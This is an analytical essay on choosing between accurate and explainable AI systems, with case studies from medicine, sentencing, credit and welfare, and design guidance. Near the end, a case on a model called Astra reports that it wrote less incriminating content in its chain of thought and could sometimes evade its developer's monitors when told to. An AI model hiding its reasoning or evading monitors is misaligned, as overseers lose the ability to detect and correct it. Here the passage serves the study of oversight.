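| | Explained system | Unexplained system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at first | 100 | 70 |
| Share of errors corrected | 40% | 10% |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 7 |
| **Errors remaining** | **60** | **63** |

The explained system starts with 30 more errors but ends with three fewer. It comes out ahead only if people correct more than 37% of its errors, because at exactly 37% both systems leave 63. The general rule is:

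correction rate needed = 1 − (unexplained errors ÷ explained errors) × (1 − unexplained correction rate)

If the explained system still makes 100 errors and people still correct 10% of the unexplained system's errors, the rate needed depends on how accurate the unexplained system is:

| Unexplained system's errors at first | Correction rate the explained system must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55% |
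| 70 | 37% |
| 90 | 19% |
| 99 | 11% |

An explainable system that is slightly less accurate than an opaque one can make up for the difference if its explanations make errors slightly more likely to be corrected. Making up for a large gap in accuracy would require an unusually effective appeals process.

Even 37% may be hard to reach, because people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. Suppose half of each system's errors are wrongful refusals of credit and the other half are wrongful approvals, which nobody reports. The explained system then makes 50 wrongful refusals, and appeals would have to overturn 74% of them to produce 37 corrections. The unexplained system's seven corrections would be 20% of its 35 wrongful refusals.

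Appeals can also introduce new mistakes. The explained system would end with 64 errors and lose its advantage if reviewers wrongly reversed four of its 900 correct decisions and the other system's appeals caused no such reversals. The comparison also counts all errors equally, even though a wrongful prison sentence is far worse than a wrongly refused credit card.

The correction rates are invented, and the experiments that Buijsman cites mostly measure how people use advice, not how often appeals succeed. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leaves fewer mistakes after people have used and corrected it, there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with an explained one. Anyone who still objects to the opaque system has to rely on autonomy, dignity or another value besides the results.

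### A minimum, one factor or a tie-breaker

People who accept that explanations matter can still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for them. The strictest approach requires a minimum level of explanation, however much accuracy could be gained by going below it. Da Silva reports that some writers, such as Maclure, would make AI available only if it passes a threshold of explainability.

Applied to models, this would forbid the unexplained system in the example even if people corrected none of the explained system's errors and at least 30 more people in every thousand got a wrong decision. Accuracy can also be a matter of individual rights. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that people have a moral right to a correct decision in court, whatever society would gain by denying it. Dworkin did not think courts had to use the most accurate procedure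 possible. But on this view, a court that chose a less accurate model because it could be explained might wrong the additional people it misjudged.

The minimum is easier to defend if it applies to decisions. An institution would then have to give people reasons it actually relied on and a practical way to challenge them, but it could use a black box for other parts of the process. This fits the dignity argument, which was mainly against unaccountable decisions, and Robbins's point that it is decisions that need explaining.

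A more flexible approach treats explanation as one factor among others. A hospital might accept up to five extra errors per 1,000 decisions in return for explanations. If the explained system left 60 errors after people made corrections and the other left 63, the hospital would choose the explained one. If people corrected only 20% of the explained system's errors, it would leave 80, and the hospital would reject it. This approach can take account of costs and urgency, but somebody has to decide how many extra errors to accept for explanations. A developer who cares mostly about accuracy could set that number so low that explanations almost never outweigh it.

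The least demanding approach is to prefer the more explainable of two equally accurate systems. Rudin takes this approach in proposing to forbid black boxes for some high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. This sacrifices no accuracy, but its effect depends on how close two scores must be to count as equal. The emergency-department models scored 0.8208 and 0.8168, which are equal when rounded to two decimal places but not to three.

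The approaches have different implications for sentencing, diagnosis and credit:

| | Minimum, applied to decisions | One factor | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | A score cannot affect the sentence unless the defendant can check and challenge it | A secret score needs a large gain in accuracy to be acceptable | A public score replaces an equally accurate secret one |
| Diagnosis | The doctor must be able to explain the findings and options, but can use a black box to look for problems | A black box may win when speed matters and later correction is unlikely | The more accurate model wins, however small its lead |
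| Credit | Every refusal comes with true reasons and a way to correct mistakes | The lender weighs better predictions against mistaken refusals that applicants cannot correct | A readable model wins only if it matches the black box |

In sentencing, the case for requiring a minimum level of explainability is strong, because the state is imposing a severe harm on someone who cannot opt out. Wisconsin's Supreme Court came closer to treating explainability as one factor among several when it let the judge in Loomis consider a secret score, produced by COMPAS, alongside other information. The choice between these approaches matters less here because a public list of a few rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, so even using explainability only as a tie-breaker would have favoured replacing the secret score.

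The approaches differ more in diagnosis. Mirai's AUC was about 0.05 higher than AsymMirai's, so someone who uses explanation only as a tie-breaker would choose Mirai, while someone who treats it as one factor could choose either. The British juries' votes on healthcare suggest that many patients would give explanations little weight when the gap in accuracy is large. A minimum standard of explanation would probably rule Mirai out if it applied to the model. If it applied to the decision instead, Mirai could be allowed to flag mammograms, provided that a radiologist could explain the diagnosis from the images and further tests.

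Buijsman gives a similar example, an AI system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system suggests possible explanations for a patient's condition and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that other doctors can check, and never has to cite the AI as a reason. This works only if doctors can still judge for themselves which tests a patient needs.

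Credit decisions fall somewhere in between. A refusal can change a person's life, but lenders can usually review it later, and a black box may approve people whom an interpretable model would refuse. Lenders could adapt an arrangement that Buijsman describes at a health insurer, where an AI system approves the claims it scores highly and employees decide the rest without seeing any AI advice.

Suppose a lender's black box approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and loan officers approve another 100 after reading the remaining 300 files. An officer could explain each of the 200 refusals, and the lender would keep much of the black box's advantage in finding good borrowers. But the lender would have to pay for 300 careful reviews, and the officers would know that the model had not approved these applicants. If they began to treat that as a reason to refuse, they would be relying on the black box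 again without telling anyone.

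## How the choice was settled in the seven cases

In the seven cases, people settled the choice in research teams, courtrooms, public consultations and product launches. None of them set out to apply a minimum standard, a weighing of factors or a tie-breaker, and in several cases nobody compared two models.

| Case | Who decided | Did anyone measure the gap in accuracy? | Main value named | Who could object | What happened |
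|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The research team | Yes, about 0.02 of AUC | Patient safety | Researchers and doctors on the project | The team went ahead with readable models |
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | The company, the officials who used its score, and the court | Not the court; outside tests found little or no gap | Trade secrecy for the company, fuller information for the court | The defendant, without seeing the formula | Judges kept the score, with written warnings |
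| Credit scoring | Each lender, within the law on giving reasons | In the FICO contest, but lenders do not have to | Correcting mistakes and exposing discrimination | Refused applicants afterwards, and supervisors | Lenders may use either kind of model |
| Kidney allocation | The OPTN's committee and board | Yes, about 0.02 of the c-statistic | Fairness to older patients, simplicity | Patients, professionals and the public, before adoption | A four-factor score took effect in 2014 |
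| Citizens' juries | 36 jurors | No, the organisers invented it | Correct results in healthcare, usable reasons elsewhere | The jurors, by voting | The regulator drew on the votes in its guidance |
| Amsterdam | City officials | No published comparison with a black box | Equal treatment | The Participation Council before the pilot, applicants during it | The city ended the project |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | It measured the loss of visibility but did not publish the gain from looping | Safety through oversight | Outside researchers, after the design was finished | OpenAI released the model and disclosed the loss |

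The pneumonia team and the kidney committee both measured a real loss of accuracy and accepted it. That is weak evidence that measuring the gap leads people to choose the simpler model. The American hospital that used Mirai kept a black box with a lead of about 0.05. Also, a team that chooses the black box after an internal test has little reason to write about it.

The Wisconsin ruling did not depend on whether a public formula would predict as well, although one justice cited evidence that it would. Choosing without establishing whether the explainable option is as accurate seems to be common. INSEAD Knowledge reports that many organisations keep investing in unexplainable tools because they assume simpler ones must be worse.

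COMPAS and the European credit agencies' scores were opaque at least partly because their owners kept them secret, so a better design process might not have helped the people they scored.

Money also matters in OpenAI's case, but differently. Recurrent depth can save computing, and Kahn points out that many businesses complain about the cost of the best models. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one running at low effort and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing. At least in that range, a developer can keep a model both capable and easy to monitor by paying more for each answer.

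The decision-makers hardly ever named autonomy or dignity among their values. Credit law comes closest, since it is meant to help people contest a decision or improve their position. Elsewhere, explanations mostly helped staff find errors in a model or supervise it, and a design that works well for them may do little for a patient or an applicant.

The timing of objections may also have mattered. Before the systems went live, patients got time on dialysis restored to the kidney score, and Amsterdam's Participation Council got age removed from Smart Check. Loomis, who objected after his sentencing, got a ruling that added warnings for later defendants. But an organisation that invites early comments may already be more willing to change its plans, so timing is probably not the whole explanation.

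### Explainability as a design requirement

Engineers distinguish between what a system must do and the qualities it must have while doing it, such as speed or security. They call these qualities "non-functional requirements", and many researchers now count explainability among them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cites a 2019 definition under which an explainability requirement must name who needs the explanation, in what context, and which aspect of the system they need explained. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) adds the form of the explanation, its level of detail, and a way to check that the system meets the requirement.

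"The model must be explainable" would meet none of these criteria. For the emergency department, a hospital might write: "A triage nurse must be able to see, within one minute, which readings raised a patient's score and how correcting one would change it. In a test with 50 records that each contain a planted error, nurses must find at least 45 of the errors." The numbers are invented, but a developer could build to this requirement, and a hospital could reject a system that failed it.

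In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) explain how a team might weigh such a requirement against others. They include time in the usual trade-off, because a team with more time can often improve performance, explainability or both. They also criticise Rudin for comparing readable models that experts have refined at length with black boxes whose developers spent little effort on explanation. A fair comparison would give both the same resources.

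In their framework, the choice is a plan, and the team looks for the sequence of steps with the lowest total cost. The existing process has a cost in every period, and that cost falls as a weighted sum of performance and explainability rises.

Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that the existing process scores 0.60 for both performance and explainability. A black box with post-hoc explanations takes two months to build and scores 0.90 and 0.40. A readable model takes six months and scores 0.88 and 0.90. If each month costs 1 divided by the weighted score, a year costs:

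| Plan | Equal weights | Performance counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Black box only | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| Readable model only | **16.7** | 16.8 |
| Black box first, then the readable model from month eight | 17.1 | **15.4** |

With equal weights, the team should go straight to the readable model. If performance counts for much more, it should use the black box as a stopgap while it builds the readable one. (In practice a stopgap that works may become permanent, because nobody wants to pay for its replacement.)

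The weighted sum requires someone to give explainability a number and a weight, and Crook and colleagues supply neither. They suggest that explainability may matter more in court and performance more in medicine. A weighted sum also lets enough extra performance make up for having no explanation at all, so a team that believes it owes people a minimum of explanation has to add that as a separate condition. Crook and colleagues advise teams to ask what expertise, tools, time and money they have, what their data are like, and how much each quality matters.

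### Value-sensitive design and impact assessment

Value-sensitive design, an approach that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, starts with the people a system will affect, including those who never use it. The team identifies the values at stake, studies how people understand them, and examines how technical features support or undermine them. It moves back and forth between these three tasks as the design develops.

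A team using this method for Smart Check would have interviewed both the caseworkers who would use the scores and the applicants who could be investigated because of them. The interviews might have revealed early that the two groups wanted different things from an explanation. But the method has no rule for settling such a conflict. Some members of the Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all, and a team hired to build a scoring model may find it hard to accept that objection as a design finding.

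An impact assessment is more formal. European data protection law requires one before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The organisation has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and decide how to reduce them. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) recommends judging explanation methods within risk assessments for high-risk systems, because explanations use staff time and computing power and may reduce accuracy. It mentions fraud detection as a field where the loss of accuracy could be significant.

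The assessment comes before launch, so it can still affect the choice of model. Its weakness is that organisations usually assess their own projects. Amsterdam carried out assessments and its professional advisers approved the plan, but the Participation Council thought scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

### The British guidance

The most detailed instructions for choosing a model come from the ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, part of the guidance that the regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute after the citizens' juries. A team should:

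1. Find out what its field expects and how the system could affect people.
2. Measure the accuracy and interpretability of whatever it uses now, as a baseline.
3. Consider what kind of data it has.
4. Use an interpretable model where it can.
5. Use a black box only after considering the risks, its own capacity to manage them, and whether explanation tools will give people meaningful reasons.
6. Keep a record of how it reached that decision.

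The third step affects the choice most directly. The ICO advises teams to avoid black boxes for social or demographic data, where discrimination is a particular concern, and allows more complex models for some biological and physical data. It treats unusual data, such as readings from a phone, as social data when they support decisions about people. A lender using location data would have to state what the data are supposed to indicate about a borrower. The Asian bank that used app logins to find credit-card customers might have found it difficult to explain what the logins indicated about those customers.

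Sorting data this way is not always enough. The pneumonia records looked biological, but the misleading asthma pattern came from how hospitals had treated patients. The ICO does warn that medical data can be biased and tells teams to weigh safety heavily in high-impact uses. But its general rule could still lead a team to favour the network, so the team would need to read that warning closely.

PANELFIT's *Opting for the technical solution*, European guidance for AI developers, uses a similar rule of thumb. It recommends the more interpretable model when two perform equally well. Otherwise, it suggests that accuracy may matter more in healthcare, explainability in policing, and both about equally in recruitment. The jurors' votes roughly fit this division, but the pneumonia team's decision does not, because the team wanted a readable model to keep patients safe.

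The ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, so ignoring its advice on models does not in itself break the law. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* says the regulator is reviewing the guidance because of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### Whether these methods change designs

There is much more advice than evidence about its effects. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* finds no standard way to establish which explanations a system's users need, and calls for close studies of real projects. Researchers have begun to look at how developers work. *From Quality Properties to Practice* bases its guideline on earlier research, interviews with developers and an online survey, and *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) draws on experience at Daimler Truck to propose a framework. Such work can establish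 what developers consider a good requirement, but that doesn't show whether they choose a different model after writing one.

The British guidance came out in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*). The ICO reports that some banks and insurers train black-box models as "challengers" while keeping interpretable models for decisions about customers. The challenger is trained on the same data and serves as a benchmark, or helps the team find better inputs for the interpretable model. This is evidence that companies follow the recommended pattern, but banks and insurers are heavily regulated and may have had other reasons to adopt it.

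No study seems to compare teams that used one of these methods with similar teams that did not, and the seven cases offer only hints. OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability and published the decline, which was much of what Korbak and colleagues had asked for, but it still released the model. The request clearly influenced what outsiders could learn. It may also have influenced the design, since OpenAI said it had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, but outsiders cannot tell what the company would have built otherwise.

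### Fazelpour's criticism

All these methods encourage teams to weigh accuracy against explainability. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, the philosopher Fazelpour (2024) argues that people often misunderstand what they are weighing. A model's accuracy trades off against its interpretability when none of the most accurate models is interpretable. Fazelpour disagrees with the many philosophers and policymakers who assume that an institution must then sacrifice either correct decisions or the values that interpretability serves, because a model's effects also depend on how people and institutions use it.

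One reason is that the measures may not match the values. Some American health systems used medical spending as a measure of patients' needs, but spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A model could predict spending very accurately, and help could still go to the wrong people. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. In one study that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in predictions after seeing that the predictions came from a simple decision tree.

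Another reason is that a model is often only one member of a team. Research on groups shows that the best group need not contain the best individuals, because members who make different mistakes can correct one another. A less accurate model may therefore help a doctor more if the doctor knows when to overrule it.

Systems also change over time, and an update that improves a model can make decisions worse. In this invented example, doctors use a model on 100 scans, ten of which show implants:

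| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 90 ordinary scans | 90 | 85 |
| Right on ten scans with implants | 0 | 9 |
| **Model alone** | **90** | **94** |
| Doctors judge the implant scans themselves and get eight right | 8 | 8 |
| **Doctors and model together** | **98** | **93** |

The doctors had learned where the old model failed. The updated model makes fewer mistakes, but it makes them on scans the doctors no longer check. Fazelpour notes that developers sometimes accept a less accurate update to keep a model consistent with what its users have learned about it.

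Fazelpour uses these points against Alex John London's defence of accurate black boxes in medicine. London is right that correct decisions matter most to patients, but this does not mean a hospital should install the most accurate model.

The pneumonia study fits this argument well. The network's extra 0.02 of AUC did not measure how well it identified patients who could safely go home, so patients may have lost nothing important without it, and editing the readable model could make it better suited to that decision. But the team did not test whether doctors made better decisions with one model than with the other, so the improvement is plausible but unmeasured.

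Astra is a harder test because OpenAI could argue that a model with less readable reasoning can still be safer, since it behaves better and the company monitors it more closely. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring whenever customers' requests lead the model to use tools. On Fazelpour's view, these facts are relevant, and a drop in monitorability alone does not show that Astra is less safe.

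Evidence about Astra's behaviour may depend on how much its chain of thought reveals, which has declined. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. In an invented example, Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitor catches 40. The number caught falls by half, although misbehaviour falls by only a fifth. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but counting the cases caught cannot settle the question if the monitor relies on the chain of thought. Hospital researchers, by contrast, don't need to read the model to find out whether a patient survived.

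Fazelpour does not claim that conflicts between values disappear. Wider participation can improve decisions but also delay them, as the eleven years spent on the kidney rules illustrate. Developers may also excuse any weakness in a model by promising that its users will make up for it. Fazelpour asks for new documentation of how people and models work together, because existing records mostly describe the data and the model. Without this documentation, an auditor could not check the developers' promise.

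### Questions for a design team

The cases suggest a sequence of questions for a team choosing between an accurate model and an explainable one.

1. *Has anyone made a serious attempt at an interpretable model?* The attempt should use a modern method and get as much time and expertise as the black box. For tables, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* adds to the evidence that there is no strict trade-off, though a small gap may remain. A challenger model can measure that gap without deciding anyone's case. If the only obstacle is a vendor's secrecy, the team should negotiate the contract or find another vendor.

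2. *Who needs which explanation, and for what?* A prisoner who wants to correct an entry needs the weights or a recalculated score. A patient choosing a treatment needs to know what the model's ranking measures. Transplant hospitals needed a stable order on the waiting list, which is not an explanation at all. A team that skips this question may give up accuracy for a feature that nobody can use.

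3. *Which system gives better decisions once people use it?* The team should test each model with the staff who will rely on it, count the errors that remain after correction, and do so separately for the groups it affects. It also has to check that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. A trial may be too slow or dangerous for some decisions, in which case the team should say how uncertain the comparison is.

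4. *Is any minimum owed, whatever the accuracy?* The team should write down its answer before it sees the results of the comparison, since a large gain in accuracy will make any minimum look negotiable. If a black box cannot meet the minimum, an institution may still be able to use it to choose which files to read first.

5. *Who may object, and when will someone review the choice?* People need a chance to object while the design can still change, and "do not build it" has to be a possible answer. Outsiders also need something to examine. According to Constantin, the reports that the EU's code of practice requires must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. One review at launch is not enough for a system that keeps changing. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's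 control over its chain of thought, so a developer should repeat the tests after each of those stages. A hospital or welfare office should do the same when its model, its data or the people using them change.
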